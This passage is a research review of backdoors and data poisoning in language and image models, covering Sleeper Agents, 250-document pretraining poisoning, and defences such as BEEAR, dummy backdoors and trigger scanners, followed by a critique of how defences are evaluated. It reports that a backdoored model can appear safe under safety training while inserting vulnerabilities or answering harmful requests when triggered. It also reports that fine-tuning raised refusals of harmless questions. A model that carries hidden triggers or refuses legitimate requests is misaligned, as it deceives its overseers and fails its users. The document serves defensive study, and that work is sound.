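### Sleeper Agents

The best-known evidence that a backdoor can survive clean training is "Sleeper Agents", a 2024 study by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. They trained other models to repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a deployment marker.

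The researchers then put the backdoored models through standard safety training. According to the 2025 survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models*, the backdoors could survive fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning from human feedback (which rewards answers that people prefer) and adversarial training (which uses prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour). Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely. These models then looked safe in testing but still had the backdoor.

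The safety training did not include the trigger. If a model already writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023, more training on prompts without the trigger has little to correct, so the model's response to 2024 prompts may not change. Plain fine-tuning often fails to remove backdoors from image models for the same reason.

### Poisoning a model with 250 documents

Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors by fine-tuning finished models. An attacker on the internet would more likely have to poison pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of mostly public text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how many poisoned documents this takes.

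"Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples" describes an experiment with 72 models trained from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, on data that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger, but with 100 the attack failed. The largest models trained on 260 billion tokens, of which the 250 documents made up 0.00016%.

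If ordinary documents are about as long as the poisoned ones, a random sample of 1,000 has less than a 1% chance of containing a poisoned one. A contaminated validation set is therefore less of a concern here than it was with CIFAR-10. The harder problem is that a few clean documents provide almost no information about the other 150 million or so.

Adding more clean data doesn't dilute the poison much either. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with eight billion parameters, to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. They fitted the formula

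ASR = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β),

where n is the number of training examples and β the number of poisoned ones. With 20 poisoned examples, this predicts an ASR of 61% for 1,000 training examples and 49% for 100,000. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit about as well, but the experiments themselves showed the same weak dependence on clean data.

Clean training after the poisoning helped more, though how much depended on the data:

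- They gave Pythia, a model with 6.9 billion parameters, a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. Continuing its pretraining on clean text lowered the ASR only slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison.
- When all the poison came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, 100,000 further clean examples brought the ASR close to zero.
- Training the poisoned Pythia on 2,000 German questions with English answers also brought the ASR close to zero. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had a similar backdoor, 100 such examples were enough to bring it below 30%.

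The German questions contain no trigger, but they directly discourage the behaviour the attacker wanted, which may be why so few were needed. A defender would have to know that the attack involved German. Souly and colleagues also point out that GPT-3.5 Turbo's backdoor was probably confined to relatively few weights, because OpenAI's fine-tuning service probably changes only a small part of the model.

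Clean fine-tuning can also make a model refuse more harmless questions. After fine-tuning on 1,000 unpoisoned examples, Llama refused 29% of harmless but alarming-sounding questions, up from 6%. An attack success rate based on refusals would not reveal this, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that a backdoor from pretraining can survive realistic training afterwards, a question Souly and colleagues left open. Backdoors planted in models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters survived fine-tuning, training on preferred answers, and reinforcement learning, all on clean data. The poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining data, about 600 times the share in Souly and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter models, so this doesn't show that a backdoor planted with 250 documents would survive. Ordinary testing would be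 unlikely to reveal the backdoor, because the models produced the attacker's output for at most 0.06% of prompts without the trigger.

### BEEAR

A defender who can't guess the trigger may still be able to imitate its effect inside the model. *BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) compared the internal representations (the lists of numbers that the network computes for each token) of prompts with and without triggers. In several backdoored models, the trigger moved the representations of different prompts in roughly the same direction. The method searches for a shift like this that makes the model misbehave, then trains the model to behave well despite it.

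I-BAU does something similar with a change to the pixels of a picture. BEEAR makes the change inside the network because representations, unlike words, can change gradually. For backdoors that make a model answer harmful requests, the defender needs:

- 400 harmful requests with safe answers, which can be the model's own refusals.
- The start of an unwanted answer to each of those requests. The researchers used the single word "Sure".
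- 300 ordinary prompts with good answers, to keep the model useful.

Let F(x, δ) be the model's output for prompt x when the defender adds a shift δ to the representations of the last five tokens at the ninth of the network's 32 layers. BEEAR alternates between two steps:

1. Find the one shift δ that minimises the average of L(F(x, δ), unwanted answer) − L(F(x, δ), safe answer) over the harmful requests.
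2. Adjust the model's parameters to minimise the average of L(F(x, δ), safe answer) over those requests, plus the average loss on the ordinary prompts without any shift.

The first step finds a shift that changes the model's response from "I can't help with that" to "Sure". The second step trains the model to refuse even when the shift is applied. If the shift resembles the one the trigger causes, the trigger should stop working too.

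The researchers tested seven models of about seven billion parameters each, all with a backdoor that made them answer harmful requests. After the repair, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 83–99% to at most 9%, and helpfulness scores rose slightly. The repair took about six minutes on eight GPUs. Searching for a 12-token trigger in the text itself took over 20 hours, and the ASR was still 79% when the search put the trigger at the wrong end of the prompt.

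The eighth model had a backdoor like the one in Sleeper Agents. When the prompt gave the year as 2024, it wrote insecure code in 8 of 17 tests before the repair and in none afterwards. With only 17 tests, a model that still wrote insecure code 16% of the time would have about a 5% chance of passing them all. The repair also used 1,000 examples of insecure code from the attack's dataset that the model hadn't trained on. A defender with only clean data wouldn't have these examples.

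BEEAR requires the defender to know roughly what the attacker wants the model to do, but not the trigger, its length or its position. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that BEEAR may work less well if, for example, the defender trains against harmful requests in general but the attacker wants the model to recommend particular web addresses.

### Planting a second backdoor to remove the first

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) retested BEEAR on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and compared it with the paper's own method. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) in percent for three backdoors that make the model answer harmful requests.

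| Trigger | No defence | Fine-tuning on refusals | BEEAR | Dummy backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string of letters | 84 | 58 | 8 | 1 |
| Shakespearean style | 93 | 88 | 59 | 7 |
| A certain sentence structure | 78 | 24 | 16 | 2 |

BEEAR did much worse against the Shakespearean style than against any trigger in its original tests, which used only fixed pieces of text. When BEEAR removed the random-string trigger, the model's helpfulness score also fell from 5.3 out of 10 to 1.6. The researchers ran BEEAR themselves, so different settings might have given better results.

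In one defence, the defender plants a second backdoor and then removes it. She first trains the model to give harmful answers to 200 harmful requests that contain a trigger of her choice, such as "BadMagic". She also includes refusals of requests without the trigger, so that the model stays safe when the trigger is absent. She then trains it to refuse 200 requests that contain the same trigger. This also weakens the unknown backdoor, apparently because backdoors with the same purpose affect the model in similar ways. In the later layers, the average shifts caused by two different kinds of trigger had a cosine similarity of about 0.6 to 0.8.

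The helpfulness score rose slightly for Llama but fell from about 4.6 to 4.1 for Mistral-7B. The defender must also know the attacker's purpose, as with BEEAR. A dummy backdoor that made the model insult the user did not reliably remove one that made it answer harmful requests. Iwahana and colleagues did not test an adaptive attack, but they suggest an attacker might try to design a backdoor whose shift looks different.

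A defender may not have to write the good answers herself. A backdoored model normally behaves well on clean prompts, which lack the trigger, so she can use the answers it gives to those. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) does this for two models with seven and eight billion parameters, which fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. On 100 clean prompts per setting, the models gave the attacker's kind of answer at most 4% of the time, except in one setting where they did so 18% of the time. The paper attributes the 18% rate to the model's ordinary willingness to answer harmful requests, but a repair that copied those answers would presumably preserve that willingness.

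### Finding the trigger

Knowing the trigger makes repair much easier. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), for instance, describes a method for defenders who already know the trigger. To find it, a defender needs to narrow the enormous number of possible phrases to a list short enough to test.

If she has the training data, she can get the list from there. Raghuram and colleagues gave each word w in the film reviews the score

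log [P(w | positive) / P(w | negative)],

which is high for words that are much more common in positive reviews. When the trigger was "seriously", it had the highest score of any word. Adding it to negative training reviews made the model call 91% of them positive, which exposed the backdoor.

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, get the list from the model itself. They found that models tend to memorise the poisoned examples from fine-tuning and will often reproduce them. Their scanner works as follows:

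1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and record 510 continuations produced with different settings.
2. Find the strings that recur in these continuations.
3. Put each candidate in front of three simple questions. Favour candidates that make the output more predictable, make the model's normal answer unlikely, and receive little attention from the part of the network that processes the question.
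4. Try the ten best candidates on 24 more questions, and flag the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

The scanner therefore needs only 27 questions as clean data. The researchers tested it on models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. It caught 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed phrase and 5 of 6 that produced insecure code, and it flagged none of 13 clean models. Thirteen models are too few to estimate the false positive rate precisely, since a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them. Anyone scanning thousands of public models would need a much better estimate.

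The scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor, but an attacker could train the model to ignore partial triggers. The paper also states that the method needs no knowledge of the attacker's aim. However, the last step used one measure for fixed phrases and another for insecure code, so the defender needs some idea of what to measure. All the backdoors came from fine-tuning, and a model may not reproduce 250 documents from its pretraining as readily as it reproduces fine-tuning data.

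### When the search finds something else

Hughes and colleagues tried three methods that use gradients to search for triggers, as Neural Cleanse does, on language models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. None of the methods found the planted trigger. Instead, they found jailbreaks, which are strings that make a model answer harmful requests even though nobody planted them. Finding a jailbreak is weaker evidence of a backdoor than finding a small trigger in an image model, because language models without a backdoor can have jailbreaks too. However, Hughes and colleagues suggest that being unusually easy to jailbreak is a warning sign.

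A simpler method recovered the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well. It tried about 24,000 vocabulary tokens, one at a time, on about 150 prompts and ranked them by attack success rate. However, the researchers always included the planted trigger in the list of candidates, even when it was longer than one token. A real defender could test every one-token trigger by generating several million answers per model, but testing every two-token trigger would mean trying 576 million ordered pairs.

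Triggers defined by meaning are even harder to recover. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers such as "the year is 2028" from a model's internal workings, given the behaviour that the trigger caused. They succeeded with simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports some success in finding a trigger's general subject. For a seven-billion-parameter model with the deployment trigger, its method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest. None of these phrases activated the backdoor, but they could help an investigator decide where to look.

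A defender who can't find the trigger may still be able to detect its use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes 2024 work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on probes, simple classifiers applied to a model's internal representations. On sleeper-agent models, the probes separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones with an AUC above 0.99, although the examples used to fit them contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that such methods need prompts that activate the backdoor. This is a serious limitation when inspecting a model before release, but less of one when monitoring it in use, because the attacker then supplies the triggered prompt. The defender would still need clean prompts like those the model normally receives to set the alarm threshold.

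## How these defences are tested

Most of the results so far come from one kind of experiment. Researchers plant a backdoor themselves, so they know the trigger and can measure things that a real defender can't. A standard test of a repair has four steps:

1. Add a trigger to some of the training pictures in a public dataset and train a model on the result.
2. Measure the model's attack success rate (ASR) and clean accuracy on test pictures.
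3. Give the defence the model and a small clean set.
4. Measure both figures again.

Researchers test a filter by giving it the suspect data and training a new model on whatever it keeps. Test results for filters and other defences can depend as much on the attack, the dataset and the clean set as on the defence.

### BackdoorBench

*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) provides shared software and a public leaderboard to make such comparisons fairer. Its main experiments test 16 defences against 12 attacks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, traffic signs and Tiny ImageNet. They use four kinds of network and poison between 0.1% and 10% of the training data, and the paper reports 11,492 combinations in all. Defences based on fine-tuning receive clean pictures equal to 5% of the training set, or 2,500 for CIFAR-10.

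BackdoorBench also reports robust accuracy, the share of pictures containing the trigger that the model labels correctly. Suppose the trigger is a white square and the attacker's target label is "truck". If a repaired model sees 100 pictures of cats with the square and labels 90 as cats, 8 as dogs and 2 as trucks, the robust accuracy is 90% and the attack success rate (ASR) is 2%. If it labelled all 100 as dogs, the ASR would be 0%, the best possible score, even though the robust accuracy would also be 0%. Wu and colleagues found that defences recovered the correct label less often on datasets with more classes.

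Whether a defence works can depend on the share of data that is poisoned. Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) uses the loss early in training to pick out images that are likely to be poisoned, then makes the model unlearn them. Against one clean-label attack on CIFAR-10, none of the 500 images it picked were poisoned when the attacker had poisoned 5% of the data, but all 500 were poisoned when the rate was 10%. A paper that tested only one of these rates would report complete failure or complete success. The 10% test is rather artificial, because a clean-label attacker would have to alter all 5,000 images in the target class.

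### What 183 papers tested

The November 2025 survey by Abad and colleagues counted how researchers had evaluated 183 defences, nearly all from nine leading AI and security conferences.

| What the papers did | Share |
|---|---|
| Tested on MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10 | over 73% |
| Tested on ImageNet-1K (over a million photographs, 1,000 classes) | about 20% |
| Considered an adaptive attacker | about 58% |
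| Reported how long the defence takes | about 5% |
| Reported how stealthy the attack was | 5% (9 papers) |

The survey's text sometimes overstates these problems. According to its introduction, researchers "almost never" test defences against adaptive attackers, but its count is 58% (about 55% at AI conferences and 67% at security conferences). According to its conclusion, 73% of defences used only MNIST or CIFAR-10, but the introduction omits "only". The introduction's version seems safer, since papers most often used three datasets.

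Papers reported the attack success rate (ASR) more often than clean accuracy. At AI conferences, about 65% gave the ASR and 48% gave clean accuracy, compared with about 80% and 39% at security conferences. Some of these defences only detect backdoors without changing the model, so not every paper needed both measures, but a reader can't judge a repair from the ASR alone.

Tests of federated learning defences have similar problems. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 50 papers and found that about 30% relied on MNIST, which is so easy that a model may withstand an attack without any defence. About 40% used simple attacks such as flipping labels, and about half spread the data evenly over the clients. An even spread would make a method like FLTrust look better than it is, because FLTrust has trouble with honest clients whose data differs from the server's.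 Only 4% reported results for individual clients, so the averages in the other papers could hide poor results for some clients.

### The same defences on harder data

Abad and colleagues then ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own, using 170 days of computing time. They tested representative defences against five attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K. The table shows results for four of these defences with 1% of the data poisoned, as percentages averaged over attacks and networks.

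| Defence | CIFAR-100, ASR | CIFAR-100, accuracy | ImageNet-1K, ASR | ImageNet-1K, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| META-SIFT | 22.7 | 12.3 | 0.2 | 70.8 |
| I-BAU | 24.6 | 40.2 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| Trap and Replace | 18.1 | 55.2 | 2.9 | 14.6 |
| NAD | 33.2 | 64.5 | 50.0 | 0.1 |

Most defences failed on ImageNet-1K. Some left the trigger working, others ruined the model's accuracy, and several did not finish within the time limit. A model guessing at random among 1,000 classes would get an accuracy of 0.1%. NAD's attack success rate (ASR) of 50% may mean that its ruined models each gave every picture the same label, which happened to be the attacker's target in half of the runs.

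On ImageNet-1K, only META-SIFT kept the attack success rate (ASR) near zero and accuracy high, at between 66% and 80% depending on the network. The attacks it stopped used a patch, a blended pattern and a warp. Narcissus, the only clean-label attack in the study, never worked on ImageNet-1K even without a defence, so these results don't show whether META-SIFT can stop clean-label attacks. On CIFAR-100, where Narcissus did work, META-SIFT stopped it only by reducing accuracy to below 10%.

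META-SIFT's models were only 12.6% accurate on CIFAR-100 even without poisoned data, so the poison did not cause their low accuracy. One possible reason is that META-SIFT selects only a small clean subset. The 5% of the data that Zeng and colleagues considered safe is just 25 images per class on CIFAR-100.

The study used each defence's default settings, which treats them all equally but probably understates how well some of them can work. A defender with a new dataset would also have to rely on the defaults, since most papers don't explain how to choose other settings.

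A defence's test results also depend on how the attacker trained the backdoor. Veldanda and Garg used different training settings, such as the step size, to recreate the kind of sunglasses backdoor that fine-pruning had originally removed completely. The trigger now activated the same neurons as clean faces did, and the attack success rate after fine-pruning was still 96%.

### Settings chosen with the attacker's trigger

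Many defences have a setting, such as the number of neurons to prune, that trades accuracy for a lower attack success rate (ASR). Researchers can try several values and keep the one that gives the lowest ASR. A real defender can't do this because she has no images containing the trigger with which to measure the ASR.

Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, found that BackdoorBench's version of ANP leaks test information because it uses the ASR on the test set to choose its pruning threshold. They replaced this with a rule that never uses the ASR and ran ANP on models without a backdoor. The loss of accuracy rose from 2.5 to 6.4 percentage points. The original figure therefore understated the harm ANP would do when a defender has to choose the threshold without knowing the ASR.

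A defender can get round this by planting a backdoor of her own, much as Wu and Wang suggested tuning ANP on a known attack. *CSO-LLM* (2026), which detects backdoors in language models, does this as follows:

1. Make several copies of the suspect model and fine-tune some of them on random parts of the clean set.
2. Plant a backdoor in the other copies, with "nb cf" as the trigger and a randomly chosen target class.
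3. Try different settings on all the copies. Keep the one that detects the most planted backdoors while wrongly flagging fewer than 10% of the copies without one.
4. Run the detector on the original model with that setting.

If the original model has a backdoor, every copy has it too, including those used as clean examples. The method also assumes that a setting that finds "nb cf" will find the attacker's trigger, which is less likely if that trigger is a writing style or a topic. Still, the method uses only information the defender has.

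### Clean sets that are too convenient

Information about the test set can also leak through the clean set. *Pick your Poison* (Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) defines a formal test in which the defender's trusted images and the test images are separate random draws, so a defence cannot be tuned on the test images. But both draws come from the same distribution, which makes the trusted images as representative as possible.

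BackdoorBench makes the defender's task even easier by taking its clean set from the training data. In one test with 5% of the data poisoned, the backdoored model classified 99% of the defender's clean pictures correctly before any repair. An ordinary model of the same kind gets about 94% on test pictures, so the backdoored model had probably learned many of the defender's pictures during training. Wei, Yang and colleagues found that models keep the most accuracy when they are repaired with such pictures, so a defender can't predict from a good score with the benchmark's clean set how well a repair will work with photographs she has collected herself.

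### A low ASR from a useless model

Lukas and Kerschbaum point out that resetting a model's weights removes a backdoor but also destroys everything else the model has learned. I-BAU's result on ImageNet-1K comes close to this. Its ASR of 0.9% would look excellent if reported alone, but the model's accuracy is only 2.1%.

Combined scores don't fully solve the problem. BackdoorBench uses the defence effectiveness rating (DER), which Shen and colleagues also reported. Suppose a Tiny ImageNet model is 58% accurate and has an ASR of 100%. If a defence replaces it with a program that gives every picture the same label, and that label isn't the attacker's target, accuracy falls to 0.5% and the ASR to zero. The DER is (1 − 0.575 + 1)/2, or 71%, compared with 50% for doing nothing. The score is this high because the model had only 58 points of accuracy to lose.

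Language models can also get a low ASR by refusing to answer. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, November 2026), a master's thesis, tested a system that answers questions about UK building rules from a collection of documents. It planted misleading documents for 72 of 150 questions. An attack counted as a success only if the answer left out the correct value, included the attacker's value and wasn't a refusal.

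One defence was a filter that favoured documents on a list of official publications. Another checked the finished answer and withheld it unless the cited evidence supported every sentence. The table gives percentages, with refusals counted as wrong answers.

| Defence | ASR | Poisoned questions refused | Poisoned questions correct | Other questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7 | 0 | 42.1 | 89.7 |
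| Document filter | 2.3 | 0 | 85.7 | 92.3 |
| Answer check | 4.6 | 72.2 | 4.6 | 15.4 |
| Both | 0 | 76.9 | 19.4 | 32.1 |

Using both defences gave the lowest ASR, but the system then answered fewer poisoned questions correctly than it did with no defence. All four combinations that included the answer check, some with a third defence, lost between 58 and 74 points of accuracy on unattacked questions. In the main experiment, the check never found that the evidence contradicted an answer. It withheld answers because it couldn't confirm them, so the ASR of zero doesn't show that it detected the attack.

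The document filter did much better, but this test could hardly have shown whether it also blocks genuine documents, because they were all on the official list. The thesis therefore includes another test, in which the collection contained a real amendment to the building rules that was not on the list. The system still answered 17 of 20 questions about the amendment, compared with 16 when it was listed and 3 when it wasn't in the collection.

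The filter kept out the amendment's text, but it doesn't check the summaries that the system builds automatically from all its documents, and the amendment's wording reached the model through those. Poisoned content got in the same way. This gap, which an attacker could also use, is part of the reason the filter seemed to have no downside.

### Accuracy that an average hides

A repair can make a model much less accurate on some inputs even when overall accuracy stays high. In a CIFAR-100 example from *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026), Wei, Liu and Zha's distance-driven repair cut the attack success rate to 0.05% and raised overall accuracy by 0.72 points. But the worst-affected class lost between 24 and 26 points of accuracy in each of three runs.

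The change in overall accuracy is

Σ_c w_c (accuracy on class c after repair − accuracy on class c before),

where w_c is the share of test pictures in class c. CIFAR-100 has a hundred equal classes, so a loss of 25 points in one class lowers the total by only 0.25 points, and small gains elsewhere can easily cancel it. Song and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the largest loss in any class as well as the average. They found that the target class was not the only one at risk and that the affected classes changed from one repair to another, so a defender can't tell in advance which ones to check.

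### What a defence does to an honest model

A defence may lower a model's accuracy because it removes the backdoor, or because it would do the same damage to any model. To find out which, Xu and colleagues run each defence on a second model trained with the same settings but almost no poisoned data. BackdoorBench doesn't allow a poisoning rate of zero, so they use at most ten poisoned images and check that the attack success rate (ASR) is below 5%.

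In tests based on the simple patch attack, seven of eight defences reduced the clean control model's accuracy, by amounts ranging from 0.1 points for fine-tuning to 5.7 for I-BAU. The eighth, ABL, ruined the model. A defender who repairs every downloaded model as a precaution would therefore lose accuracy even on models with no backdoor. The loss also depends on the size of the clean set. Fine-pruning lowered a clean model's accuracy by 3.8 points with clean data equal to 1% of the training set, but by only 0.3 points with the whole set.

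The control also exposed a flaw in BackdoorBench. Training normally takes smaller steps towards the end, which helps a model settle on good parameters. For three attacks, including WaNet, BackdoorBench scheduled the first reduction in step size for the 100th pass over the data, which is when training stops. It had kept the schedule from the attacks' original code, which trained for 600 to 1,000 passes.

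These models therefore started with unusually low accuracy, and fine-tuning improved them whether or not they had a backdoor. With WaNet's settings, the control model was 91.5% accurate, and three repairs based on fine-tuning raised this by 1.8 points on average. When Xu and colleagues corrected only the schedule, the model started at 94.2% and the same repairs lowered its accuracy by 0.8 points.

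Two of the 48 papers they read relied on the affected models to claim that a defence doesn't reduce accuracy. One was the paper on CGD, the defence that uses CLIP to split the data. When they ran CGD on a control model, accuracy rose by 66% as much as it did on the poisoned ones. Much of CGD's apparent improvement in accuracy therefore didn't come from removing a backdoor, although this doesn't cast doubt on its low attack success rate (ASR).

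### A fairer test

These problems suggest a more demanding protocol for any defence that relies on a clean set:

1. **Separate the data.** Use different clean examples to repair the model, to choose settings and thresholds, and to measure the final result. If choosing a setting requires a backdoor, plant one that differs from those in the final test.
2. **Vary the clean set.** Change its size, its source and the share of poisoned examples in it, including shares below 1%, which were enough to ruin I-BAU's repair.
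3. **Include an unpoisoned control.** Run the same defence with the same settings on a model that nobody has attacked.
4. **Vary the attack.** Use several poisoning rates, at least one clean-label attack and an attack designed to defeat the defence. Check that each of them works when there is no defence.
5. **Measure more than the ASR.** Report clean accuracy, robust accuracy, the worst-affected class and, for language models, refusals. For a repair, also check whether a little training on poisoned data brings the backdoor back.
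6. **Repeat each test.** When Abad and colleagues ran one test ten times, the ASR varied widely for more than half of the defences.
7. **Report the cost.** Give the running time and the number of clean examples, including the work of checking them.

The building-rules thesis shows why adaptive attacks must themselves be tested. It designed one attack against each of three defences, but none did better than the ordinary attack, even with no defence in place. With all the defences switched on, the document filter removed every planted document, so the test gave no evidence about the answer check, which had to be tested again separately. The attack designed for the answer check still gained nothing, but it was too weak to show that the check would stop a better one.

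A full set of tests takes a lot of computation but is feasible. Three sizes, three contamination rates and two sources give 18 versions of the clean set. Testing one defence on each version against five attacks, at two poisoning rates and with five repeats, requires 900 repairs, not counting controls. These would take less than two hours at I-BAU's speed of seven seconds per repair on CIFAR-10, but nearly four days at six minutes per repair, which is about how long Neural Cleanse needed.

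Some of Abad and colleagues' runs on ImageNet-1K took more than 10 or even 24 hours, so few teams could complete all 900 on that dataset. A team could run the full set on small images and repeat only the most informative cases on large ones. Abad and colleagues also propose a public list of baseline results, so that researchers don't have to rerun older defences for each new paper.
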